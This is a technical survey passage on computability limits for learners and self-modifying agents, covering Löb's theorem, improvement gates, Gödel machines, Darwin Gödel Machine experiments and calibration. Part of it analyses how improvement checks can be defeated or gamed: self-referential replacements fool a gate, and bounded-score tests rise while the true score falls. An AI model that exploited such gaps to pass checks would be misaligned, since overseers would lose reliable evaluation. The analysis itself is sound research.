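*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* makes the stronger claim that retrieval gives language models an "absolute escape" from the diagonal limits. Its theorem states that for some set of correct answers, every ordinary model hallucinates but a model with an oracle doesn't. The claim about the model with an oracle is true by definition, because the proof defines the correct answer to each question as the oracle's answer, which the model then repeats.

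The proof of the other half has a gap. It builds a different oracle for each model, chosen to contradict that model's answer to one question, but the theorem needs one oracle for all models. A halting oracle would fill the gap, because no ordinary model can answer every halting question.

The repaired theorem would be about halting oracles. A model with a fixed database and search program is still computable, so a searchable set of documents is not a halting oracle.

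The paper also reports an experiment with the small language model Mistral-7B. The researchers wrote a collection of invented scientific facts, so that the model could not already know them, and asked 1,000 questions. They compared retrieval, further training on the new facts, and a combination that retrieves facts at first and then trains the model on those it needs often:

| System | Accuracy | Accuracy with 15% noise in the documents |
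|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 98.6% | 76.5% |
| Further training only | 81.0% | not applicable |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.3% |

Retrieval worked well when the documents were correct but much less well when they contained errors. Further training alone also made the model forget. Its accuracy on a general trivia test fell by 12.4%, compared with 1.1% for the combination. These results concern looking up and remembering facts, which a program can do perfectly. They are evidence that a good source helps, but they don't test whether retrieval overcomes a limit on computability.

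The paper describes further training as an "internalized oracle". But an update rule that a program carries out is part of the learner, and only the new facts come from outside.

Teachers and experiments can also supply facts that a learner could not have worked out. If a reliable teacher sent a single message naming the program that generates the data, the learner could predict any computable sequence. But this is guaranteed only if we assume the teacher is reliable. If the world produces both the digits and the teacher's messages, it can send an empty message every time and make each prediction wrong as before. Choosing its own experiments doesn't help the learner in such a world, because the world can run the learner's program to predict its choices.

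### Open-ended evolution

Biological evolution seems to keep producing new kinds of organism without starting from a list of them. Artificial life researchers try to build programs that do the same, and call this open-ended evolution. If a learner could evolve this way, its supply of hypotheses might seem to have no fixed limit.

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) defines open-endedness for systems where a program can compute the state at any time from the starting state and the time. Such a system is open-ended if it eventually exceeds every level of complexity it reaches. By this definition, a program that counts 0, 1, 2, ... forever is open-ended, since it eventually prints numbers of any Kolmogorov complexity.

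To exclude such cases, they define strong open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps growing without large drops. They also use measures that count random strings as simple. One of these, sophistication, splits a short description of an object into a program that captures its structure and an input that supplies the random remainder. It measures only the program's length. A random string has almost no sophistication because its program only has to print the input.

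They call a system adapted at a given time if some short program can compute the environment from the system's state at that time. They prove that if a system is adapted at infinitely many times, and its adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no program can list infinitely many of those times.

The proof is roughly that if a program could compute the i-th time from i, then that program and i would together describe the i-th adapted state. For infinitely many i, the number i is random and this description of the state is about as short as any. Its structural part is then the same program each time, apart from a very slowly growing term. So sophistication keeps dropping back to a low level, which cannot happen under strong open-ended evolution.

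Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conclude that strong open-ended evolution requires undecidability. Their result implies the stronger claim that a computable system in a computable environment never has strong open-ended evolution in their sense. A program can list the times when the system is adapted by trying all the short programs on each state, in rotation, and noting when one of them outputs the environment. Because these times can be listed, the full series of adapted states can't show strong open-ended evolution.

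Their example of a system that does have it, taken from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is uncomputable. Chaitin modelled evolution as a random walk among programs that try to name ever larger numbers. A mutation survives if the new program names a larger number than the old one. Deciding this for every mutation requires solving the halting problem, because some mutated programs never halt. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues suggest that the biosphere approximates such a process, with extinction showing when an organism has failed to adapt. A computer simulation of that approximation would be an ordinary program, and any predictions it made would have their own bad sequence.

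## Can an agent extend its axioms or rewrite its code past the limit?

An agent that adds axioms to its formal system can prove things it couldn't prove before, and an agent that rewrites its code can predict sequences it used to get wrong. Neither change takes the agent past the limit if a program determines all the changes, because the agent and its way of changing are then one program, and the limit applies to that program too. An agent could go further with the right additions, but no program can always pick the right ones.

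### Adding consistency statements

Gödel's second theorem suggests a way to strengthen a formal system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, which is consistent but can't prove its own consistency. We add the statement "T₀ is consistent" as an axiom to get T₁. T₁ can't prove its own consistency either, so we add that statement to get T₂, and so on. Stage ω collects the axioms of all the finite stages. It can't prove its own consistency either, so stage ω + 1 adds that statement. The labels ω and ω + 1 are ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers.

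Turing studied such sequences in his dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, published 1939), hoping to overcome incompleteness. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines an ordinal logic as a uniform computable way of assigning a formal system to each ordinal that a program can describe. Turing proved that for every true sentence of the form "program p never halts", some version of stage ω + 1 proves it.

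There are many versions because a statement that a system is consistent has to specify the system's axioms, usually by a program that lists them. Different programs can produce the same list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* shows that this freedom does all the work, and that the trick already succeeds at the first stage:

1. Write a program that lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic while it runs p on the side. If p ever halts, the program adds "0 = 1" to the list.
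2. If p never halts, the list contains exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic.
3. Peano arithmetic proves that if the list is consistent, p never halts.
4. Adding the axiom "this list is consistent" therefore gives a proof that p never halts.

But the new axiom is true only if p never halts, so an agent has to know that p never halts before it can safely add the axiom. Turing used the same trick at stage ω. His program lists the finite stages for as long as p runs. If p halts, the program switches to the axioms of stage ω + 1, so stage ω would prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, be inconsistent.

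### Feferman's theorem

Turing also considered a stronger addition, local reflection, which adds the axiom "if T proves S, then S" for every sentence S. He conjectured that repeating this would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962. Everything that local reflection proves, however often we repeat it, follows from Peano arithmetic plus true sentences of the form "program p never halts". Some true sentences of the form "program p halts on every input" don't follow from these.

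Feferman then proved that adding uniform reflection instead of local reflection makes every true sentence of arithmetic provable at some stage. Uniform reflection adds, for every property P that arithmetic can express, the axiom "for every number x, if T proves that x has P, then x has P". Local reflection gives only the separate cases for 0, 1, 2 and so on.

In *Feferman's Completeness Theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2025) give a simpler proof that also shows where the difficulty lies. For any arithmetical sentence S, they construct a program that orders some numbers. The order is suitable for the stages if it contains no infinite descending sequence, which is the case exactly when S is true. Repeating uniform reflection along this order, with one more stage on top, proves S.

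If S is false, the construction produces an order with an infinite descending sequence, and the system built along that order still proves S. An agent therefore has to tell good orders from bad ones, which for these orders means knowing whether S is true. Recognising good orders in general is even harder, since a method for doing so would settle every sentence of arithmetic.

The agent also cannot settle on one good order and follow it forever. Pakhomov and colleagues note that a program can list the axioms of the system built along any single computable order. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove every true sentence of the form "program p never halts", because otherwise we could decide halting. They also find that, for any true sentence of the form "program p halts on every input", surprisingly few stages are enough to prove it, since some suitable order does so by stage ω + 1.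 They regard this as a negative result, because it makes the number of stages a poor measure of how hard a sentence is to prove.

A person can keep adding consistency statements, as Lucas emphasised in his argument against mechanism, but so can a program.

### What new axioms do for a learner

Axioms matter for prediction because a learner can use proofs to avoid programs that run forever. Suppose a learner lists programs that Peano arithmetic proves always output a digit, and predicts from the first one that fits the data. If the list also includes every sequence that ends in all 0s, the learner always has a prediction to make, and it learns every sequence on the list. The sequence built to make each of its predictions wrong is computable, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that any program for it always outputs a digit. If it could, the program would be on the list and the learner would learn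 the sequence.

Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent does not let this learner learn any new sequences. The axiom is equivalent to the statement that program p, which searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, never halts. Suppose the new axiom lets us prove that some program e always halts. Then Peano arithmetic alone proves that a program which runs e and p side by side, and stops as soon as either does, always halts. Since p never halts, this program computes the same function as e, so the old learner could already learn the sequence. Local reflection adds no new sequences either, because its theorems follow from true sentences of the same form.

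Uniform reflection helps. It lets the learner prove that every program on the old list always halts, so the old learner always makes a prediction and its bad sequence continues forever. That sequence joins the new list, and the stronger learner predicts it but has a new bad sequence of its own. If a program chooses the order in which to add reflection axioms, all the axioms it will ever add can go into one list, and the resulting learner also has a bad sequence. Adding an axiom that makes the system inconsistent is worse than adding none, because the system then proves that every program halts, and the learner may wait forever for one that doesn't.

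### Löb's theorem

An agent might hope to justify a new version of itself by proving that the new version reasons correctly. A theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits this approach. If a system T proves "if T proves S, then S" for some sentence S, then T already proves S. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

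The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S".
2. Let T′ be T with the negation of S as an extra axiom. T′ proves that T does not prove S.
3. T′ leads to a contradiction exactly when T proves S. So T′ has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ is inconsistent, and therefore T proves S.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying agents and called the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves its goal, and it can build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b achieves the goal. To conclude that b achieves the goal, the agent also needs the statement "if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal".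 By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if it already proves that b achieves the goal. But the point of building a faster successor is to find actions that the agent hasn't worked out. So the agent cannot approve the successor in advance, even though the successor is as reliable as the agent itself.

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. If its own system adds ten rounds of uniform reflection to Peano arithmetic, it can approve a successor whose system has nine rounds, which can approve one with eight, and so on. The tenth successor uses Peano arithmetic alone and can't approve another successor that uses it.

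Loosening the standard of proof can cause the opposite problem. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a procrastination paradox, in which faulty self-trust lets an agent put off an important task forever. For example, an agent that has to press a button once might reason that it can wait because its next version will make sure the button gets pressed. If every later version reasons the same way, the button is never pressed.

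Several proposals require the agent to establish less. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, so that the first agent has to judge only particular conclusions. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of the code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes a logic in which agents may believe something without believing that they believe it, and Löb's theorem isn't derivable. An agent that reasons about its own proofs in Peano arithmetic can't use this approach, because whenever Peano arithmetic proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable.

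*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers estimates that later arguments may overturn. An agent that learns there is a good argument for a quantity being large could raise its estimate without seeing the argument. The paper suggests that Löb's theorem plausibly doesn't apply to such estimates, but does not prove it. Logical induction also replaces proof with revisable judgement, by giving sentences probabilities that change over time.

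The Löbian obstacle concerns what an agent can prove about a change. An agent that doesn't insist on proof can simply make the change.

### An agent that rewrites all of its code

An agent that can replace any part of itself, including the part that decides on replacements, is still a fixed learner if its starting code and the data determine each new version. The general rule in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* also covers this case, since it allows an agent's training methods, evaluators and improvers to all change.

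Rewriting its own code can still make an agent faster and more accurate on the problems it encounters, but it is hard to tell which rewrites are improvements.

### No perfect test for improvements

Moser and colleagues study a gate, a program that takes a current agent p and a proposed replacement q and decides whether to accept q. The gate must halt on every input. In their simplest case, an agent's true score is 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. Replacing p with q is an improvement if q has the higher true score.

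They prove that no such gate accepts all improvements and nothing else. Let p be an agent that outputs 0. By the recursion theorem, we can write a replacement q that obtains its own text, runs the gate on p and q, and does the following:

- If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted something that is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

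The proof works for any score that depends only on the function an agent computes, as long as some agent scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem.

The second theorem covers a task that seems easier because a searcher doesn't have to judge every proposal. The searcher receives the current agent and the code of a program that proposes replacements. It must return one improvement if the proposals contain any, and may otherwise report that it found none. But for any searcher, we can write a proposer on which it fails. The proposer's first suggestion is a program q, and all its other suggestions are the current agent p, which scores 0. The program q runs the searcher on this proposer, outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and outputs 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks q, then q is no better than p. If it doesn't, q is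 an improvement, and the searcher has either reported no improvement or returned p.

Moser and colleagues then consider three ways to change the gate:

- Randomness. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3. As with the randomised checker in the consistent reasoning paradox, a program without coins could then do the job perfectly, which the first theorem rules out.
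- Secrecy. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for anyone to write the program q that defeats it. That program still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts.
- Memory. A gate may judge differently depending on what it has seen. In each state of its memory it is an ordinary gate, so some replacement defeats it in that state.

Dividing the work between a proposing agent and a reviewing agent doesn't help, because one program can simulate both. The theorems don't apply when a person must approve the changes, unless a program could reproduce the person's verdicts.

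### Tests with a time limit

A gate can be perfect if we replace the true score with a bounded score that counts an output only if it arrives within T steps. We also limit the number of proposals and the time for producing each one. The gate then runs every proposal for T steps and returns one that beats the current agent, if any does.

The diagonal argument fails here because the program q has to run the gate before it can do the opposite of what the gate outputs. The gate itself runs candidates for up to T steps each, so running it takes more than T steps. q therefore misses the deadline, and its bounded score is 0. The limits can vary, as long as the gate can compute them in advance.

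This guarantee says nothing about the true score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the bounded score rises every time while the true score falls. With four tasks, the series has three agents. "Fast" means a correct answer within the time limit, and "slow" means a correct answer after it:

| Agent | Task 0 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
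| p₀ | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| p₁ | fast | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| p₂ | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

Each update speeds up one correct answer and ruins another. The gate registers only the gain, because the ruined answer was already too slow to count. None of these agents runs the gate or tries to deceive it.

The decline matters only if late answers have value. Otherwise, the bounded score is the right measure, and p₂ is the best of the three agents. When late answers do have value, a longer time limit exposes the problem, because all three agents then get their true scores of 4, 3 and 2. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a larger limit, but the same construction works for that limit too, with even slower agents.

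### The Gödel machine

A gate can also require a proof, as in the self-improving agent that Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*. The agent starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, which measures expected future reward and takes computing time into account. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the agent's code and a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the agent makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

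If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the way the machine searches for proofs. He notes that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. For some environments and utility functions, it never rewrites its code.

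Moser and colleagues show that a proof gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. If the current agent runs forever on input 0, a replacement that outputs 1 is an improvement, but proving this requires proving that the current agent never halts. No program can list all such cases, although a program can list all the ones that have a valid proof. If the gate missed only finitely many, we could add them to that program's list and so list every case, which is impossible.

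Programmers change software every day based on tests, mostly without proof that the changes are useful. Schmidhuber therefore overstated his case when he wrote that these limits shouldn't worry us because humans can't do much either if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful. Löb's theorem is also an obstacle to requiring such proofs when the value of a new proof searcher depends on the truth of what it will later prove.

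### Systems that test their changes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with experiments. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and ways to handle long texts.

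The system keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code. It chooses the next parent from this archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring, so a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent later. Versions that always built on the latest agent, or that used the original agent to write all the changes, did worse, so both the archive and the ability to self-modify contributed to the result.

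The language model inside the agents never changed, and neither did the program that ran the archive and chose the parents. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that does better on programming tasks is better at improving itself. This is a reasonable guess because the agents improve themselves by programming, but an agent can do well on the tests without producing good descendants. So the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor surveyed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), estimates an agent's potential from the performance of its descendants.

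Scores have continued to rise, with one 2026 system reaching 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems and 93.3% on Polyglot, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). That system used a different language model from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of self-modification. Another system keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder to tailor changes to the test.

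*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses statistics to limit the risk from a long series of changes. The agent has a limit on the total probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and each test uses up part of that limit. For example, risks of 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on never add up to more than 5%. If the evidence is unclear, the agent makes no change. There are proofs for the individual statistical methods, but the paper does not prove that combining them is safe when the agent proposes its own changes and each change affects the conditions of the next test.

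These systems don't contradict Moser and colleagues, because they measure performance on limited tests and may miss improvements. They show that an agent can improve a great deal without a perfect gate. They don't affect Putnam's theorem, which would also apply to a system that scored 100%.

### Must a certified system stop changing?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a stronger claim about self-modification. He considers a safety property, which a program has or lacks depending on the function it computes, and an update rule that turns each program into its next version. He proves that, for many properties and update rules, no program can decide for every starting program whether the update changes its safety status. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of having the same safety status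 before and after the update. He concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only once its behaviour has stopped changing.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. No program can decide the question for all starting programs, yet we may be able to prove the answer for a particular one. Here is a counterexample that meets all the conditions of the theorem. Call a program safe if it answers every number with an even number. Let the update rule be

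new(x) = old(x) + x · (old(0)/2, rounded down)

Start with a program that answers 4 to everything:

| Updates so far | Answer to 0 | Answer to 1 | Answer to 2 | Answer to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

After t updates, the program answers x with 4 + 2tx. This is always even, so every version is safe, although no two versions compute the same function. The same update rule can make other safe programs unsafe. For example, a program that answers 2 to every input is safe, but its next version answers input 1 with 3. No program can decide, for every starting program, whether the update preserves safety, but the formula 4 + 2tx shows that it does for the first program.

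Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting an agent to a small set of permitted updates can take it outside his theorem. The example shows that this restriction isn't always necessary. An agent that stops changing its code doesn't necessarily escape the limit either, because Rice's theorem also applies to programs that never change.

He extends the argument to AI systems that supervise each other, where every supervisor would need its own supervisor. The extended argument has the same gap, because a proof about one particular supervisor could end the chain. He also proves that for any check covering only finitely many of a system's answers, some system can pass the check and misbehave everywhere else. This limits tests, but a proof about a program's code can cover all its answers at once, as the formula 4 + 2tx does.

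An agent could therefore keep modifying itself under a fixed proof checker that accepts an update only with a proof that the new version is safe. If the first version is safe and the checker's axioms are true, every later version is also safe. The agent would have to reject some safe updates because it had no proof that they were safe. It would also have to leave the checker alone, or face the Löbian obstacle when it tried to replace it with another that uses the same axioms.

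## Which changes to the problem do remove the guaranteed errors?

Putnam's construction works because the world can compute the learner's prediction in time to contradict it, and because every contradicted prediction counts as a failure. Changing either condition can remove the guaranteed errors. The world might have too little computing time to run the learner, or the learner might toss coins whose results are hidden from the world. A special oracle might toss the coins instead. We might also require less than correct predictions, for example by allowing the learner to abstain or make rare errors. Time limits on tests of updates are another possible change.

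### Worlds with less computing time than the learner

A single computable learner can make only finitely many mistakes on each sequence that is computable in polynomial time. These are the sequences for which some program prints the first n digits within a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². We can computably list every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit, and write 0 whenever the program misses its limit. This gives a computable table that contains every polynomial-time sequence, so such a learner exists by Bārzdiņš's theorem.

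Filan, Hutter and Leike studied a mixture that favours short, fast programs in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). A program of k bits that takes t steps to print the digits so far gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ/t, so the mixture's total log loss is at most k + log₂ t bits. Suppose a 100-bit program prints n digits in n² steps. After a million digits, t is 10¹², and the loss is at most about 139.9 bits. Each wrong prediction adds at least one bit to the loss, so the mixture makes at most 139 errors in a million digits.

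This learner still has a bad sequence, but no polynomial-time program can produce it. Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time program can even approximate the mixture to within a fixed percentage. If one could, a polynomial-time program could also produce the sequence whose every digit differs from the approximation's prediction. The approximation would then get every digit of that sequence wrong while also making very few errors on it, which is a contradiction.

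The learner therefore needs more time than the worlds it predicts. Filan and colleagues' method for computing their mixture takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of digits. An older mixture by Jürgen Schmidhuber takes exponential time at worst and only polynomial time along any polynomial-time sequence, but it runs more slowly on its own bad sequence.

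Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that a polynomial-time predictor is enough if we fix the world's time limit in advance. Filan and colleagues point out that such a predictor can fail on worlds with a larger limit.

Extra computing time helps a learner only if it uses that time to search through the worlds that fit the limit. The alternating sequence defeats Laplace's rule without running it, so it would do so however long the rule took over each prediction. The assumption that the learner has more computing time than the world also fails if the world contains a rival with as much time as the learner, since the rival could run a copy of the learner.

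### Secret coin tosses

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Predicting a hostile world is the same game, with the learner as the first player. If the learner is a deterministic program, the second player can run it and win every round. If the learner chooses by tossing a fair coin, and the second player has to choose before seeing the result, the learner wins half the rounds on average. No strategy guarantees more, because the second player can always choose the side the learner is less likely to pick.

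The coin lowers the worst-case error rate from 1 to an expected 1/2, but it doesn't learn anything. These are the long-run error rates on two simple sequences, when Laplace's rule predicts the likelier digit and predicts 0 in a tie:

| | 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | All zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 100% | 0% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% |

Putnam's theorem still holds for the coin, because the coin never gives the correct digit a probability above one half. The tosses must also be hidden from the world. If they come from a random-number program inside the learner, a world that can run the learner can compute them, and the error rate goes back to 1.

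Randomness helps more if the goal is calibration. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) describes a forecaster as well calibrated if the event happens in about a proportion p of the cases where the forecast is close to p. In 1985, David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. For example, if it rains exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below 50%, every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high.

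The total calibration error measures the failure. For each group of days with the same forecast, the error is the difference between the number of rainy days and the number the forecast implied. The total is the sum over all groups, and in the rain example it is at least half the number of days.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on any sequence. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. So far, there have been 3 more rainy days than implied among the 40% forecasts, and 3 fewer among the 50% forecasts. The forecaster now tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%. The two errors change as follows:

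| | If the coin picks 40% | If the coin picks 50% | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3 becomes 3.6 | 3 becomes 2.5 | +0.05 |
| No rain | 3 becomes 2.6 | 3 becomes 3.5 | +0.05 |

The error can't grow much whether or not it rains. A forecaster who simply announced 40% would add 0.6 to the error if it rained. With forecasts one percentage point apart, the average increase falls to 0.005. There is always a neighbouring pair like this, with the lower forecast too low and the higher one too high, unless some forecast has no error. This is because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low.

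Randomising works only if the weather doesn't depend on which forecast the coin flip selects. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) makes this condition explicit: an adversary chooses each outcome without knowing the current forecast. If people hear the forecast and their reaction decides the outcome, the original example still defeats the randomising forecaster.

According to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026), Foster and Vohra's approach keeps the expected total error after T days to about T to the power 2/3. Later methods have slightly reduced the exponent, and no method can bring it below 0.54389. For a million days, these two exponents give errors of 10,000 and about 1,800, ignoring constant factors. In the rain example, a deterministic forecaster's error over the same period is at least 500,000.

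Calibration is still a weak form of success. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes that Foster and Vohra's result can be seen as bad news, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can imitate an expert.

A less strict test makes the secret coin unnecessary. Suppose a deterministic forecaster in the rain example alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%, and it rains after every 49.9% forecast but never after a 50.1% forecast. The strict test scores the two forecasts separately, so the error is huge. A smooth test gives nearly equal weight to nearly equal forecasts, and it rained on half of the days with forecasts near 50%, so the error is small. Sham Kakade and Foster used such tests in 2004 to obtain deterministic calibration.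 *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that the smallest achievable worst-case error under smooth tests grows like the square root of the number of days, which is 1,000 for a million days, again ignoring constants.

### Oracles that answer at random

Suppose both players of matching pennies are programs, and each has the other's code. If each simulates the other to predict its choice, neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that a halting oracle wouldn't help if both players had it.

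One proposed change is to give programs access to a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a program M, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M always halts with output 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is greater than p and no when it is smaller. When the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

Allowing randomised answers at the threshold prevents a contradiction. Suppose M queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.8, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

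- If the oracle always says yes, M never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong.
- If the oracle always says no, M always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong again.
- If the oracle says yes 20% of the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.8, and both answers are allowed.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once. An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. If u(1) and u(0) are the expected payoffs of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, it considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

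(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes.

In matching pennies, let h be the probability that the second player chooses heads. The first player gets an expected payoff of h from heads and 1 − h from tails, so the formula gives h. If h were above one half, the first player would always choose heads. The second player, using its own question to the oracle, would then always choose tails, so h would be 0. A value below one half leads to a similar contradiction. In the only consistent solution, both players choose heads with probability one half.

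This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play one. Each agent now has a correct belief about the other, although neither wins more often than it would by flipping a coin.

### Learning about agents like oneself

In the 1990s, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who start a repeated game without knowing each other's strategies will learn to predict each other if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give positive probability to what the others actually do. A large class of strategies that meets this condition is hard to find. If players consider every computable strategy and no others, a player's best response may be uncomputable, in which case the other players will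 have given it no probability.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, studied the class of strategies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. This class includes all computable strategies and the best responses of players who consider every strategy in it. A player can therefore learn about a world that contains other learners as powerful as itself.

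*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and gives a complete solution. In a known repeated game, its Bayesian players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game, they can use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting on it for a while. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1.

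The same class helps Self-AIXI, an agent that chooses its current action by predicting its own later actions instead of planning them. Earlier work assumed that the agent's real strategy was among those it considered, but did not give a class for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues show that strategies computed with a reflective oracle form such a class.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate their answers and revise its approximations. The learning strategies of Wyeth and colleagues are limit-computable too. But revisable answers don't help a program that has to predict by a deadline.

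The results also depend on exact ties. Players of matching pennies randomise only when heads and tails have exactly the same value. Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that small random changes to the payoffs almost always destroy the ties, and that the players then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class of games excludes arbitrary payoff changes, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties. This answers the objection within their model, but real payoffs may not allow exact ties.

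All players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* finds another benefit for a single learner. Suppose every even-numbered digit repeats the digit before it, and the odd-numbered digits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original mixture can fail to learn the rule. A reflective mixture learns it, because one of its hypotheses applies the rule to the even digits and copies the mixture's forecasts for the odd ones. This hypothesis and the mixture do equally well on the odd digits, so the mixture's total loss on the even digits is at most the length of the rule in bits, plus a constant. The mixture's forecasts also pass smooth calibration tests on every sequence.

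### Prices for sentences about prices

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that does this and revises the probabilities every day. For example, if the program has no fast way to work out a distant digit of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% that the digit is a 7.

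"Logical Induction" treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A program that sets these prices is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking a limited amount of money.

To find suitable prices, the program works out what a growing collection of traders would buy and sell at any given prices. The traders' orders must change continuously as prices change, so a trader who buys a share at 79 cents and sells it at 81 must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees there are prices at which the traders' combined orders can't make a profit. The program searches until it finds prices close enough to these.

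For each day n, there is a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price is below 80 cents, a share in the sentence is worth $1 and traders profit by buying, but at 80 cents or more the share is worthless and they profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of that day's sentence approaches 80 cents as n grows.

Each of these sentences is still either true or false, and anyone who computes the price precisely enough can find out which. The inductor's price is so close to 80 cents that no fast trader can profit from guessing whether it is above or below, but the inductor doesn't predict the individual answers. The proportion of true sentences also keeps returning to values close to 80%. If we replace 80 cents with 50, the sentences behave like the weather in the rain example, and the inductor's price approaches 50 cents.

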